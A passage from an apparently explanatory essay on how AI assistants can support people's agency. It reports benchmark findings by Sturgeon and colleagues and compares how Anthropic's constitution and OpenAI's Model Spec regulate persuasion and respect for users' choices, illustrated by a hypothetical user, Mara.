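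Users don't always want the reply that scores highest for supporting agency. Sturgeon and colleagues note that an experienced user may know her question is ambiguous and prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. They ask developers not to try to maximise the scores. People also disagree about which replies support agency. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, their agreement with one another was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The language model agreed more closely with their average verdict, at 0.58.

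Scores can also fall as models improve in other ways. Several versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on general progress to make assistants more supportive of people's agency.

### What two companies tell their models

Anthropic had to put this balance into words in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, and much of what it wrote on the subject concerns the routes by which Claude may influence people. Claude may change people's minds by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotions only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, which would allow an alarming account of B if B really were alarming. The constitution also includes a test much like the openness that Byrnes's commenter wanted.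 If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it has probably gone wrong.

Other parts of the constitution concern results. Anthropic wants Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing, and it accepts their reliance on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. It also wants Claude to respect people's decisions within their own lives, even when Claude disagrees. Mara could refuse the injections, and Claude could tell her it was worried.

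OpenAI has reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company's announcement, lists the five values that the guidance now follows: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty mainly restricts the route to an outcome, while harm minimisation mainly concerns the outcome itself. Human agency could concern either, since a model might protect it by avoiding certain methods or by checking that people still have real choices afterwards. OpenAI makes faithfulness the foundation, within firm limits, and treats a person's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what she values.

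Both companies therefore regulate how an outcome is brought about as well as the outcome itself, but they have different starting points. Suppose Mara has decided on A, knows that she tends to waver, and asks an AI adviser for a story that will frighten her out of choosing B. A rule that limits the means of persuasion counts against telling it, at least if the story would have to exaggerate. A rule that starts from her instructions counts in favour, because the fear would serve a decision she has already made. She would also know exactly what the adviser was doing and why, which she didn't in the earlier case, where she hadn't asked for the story.
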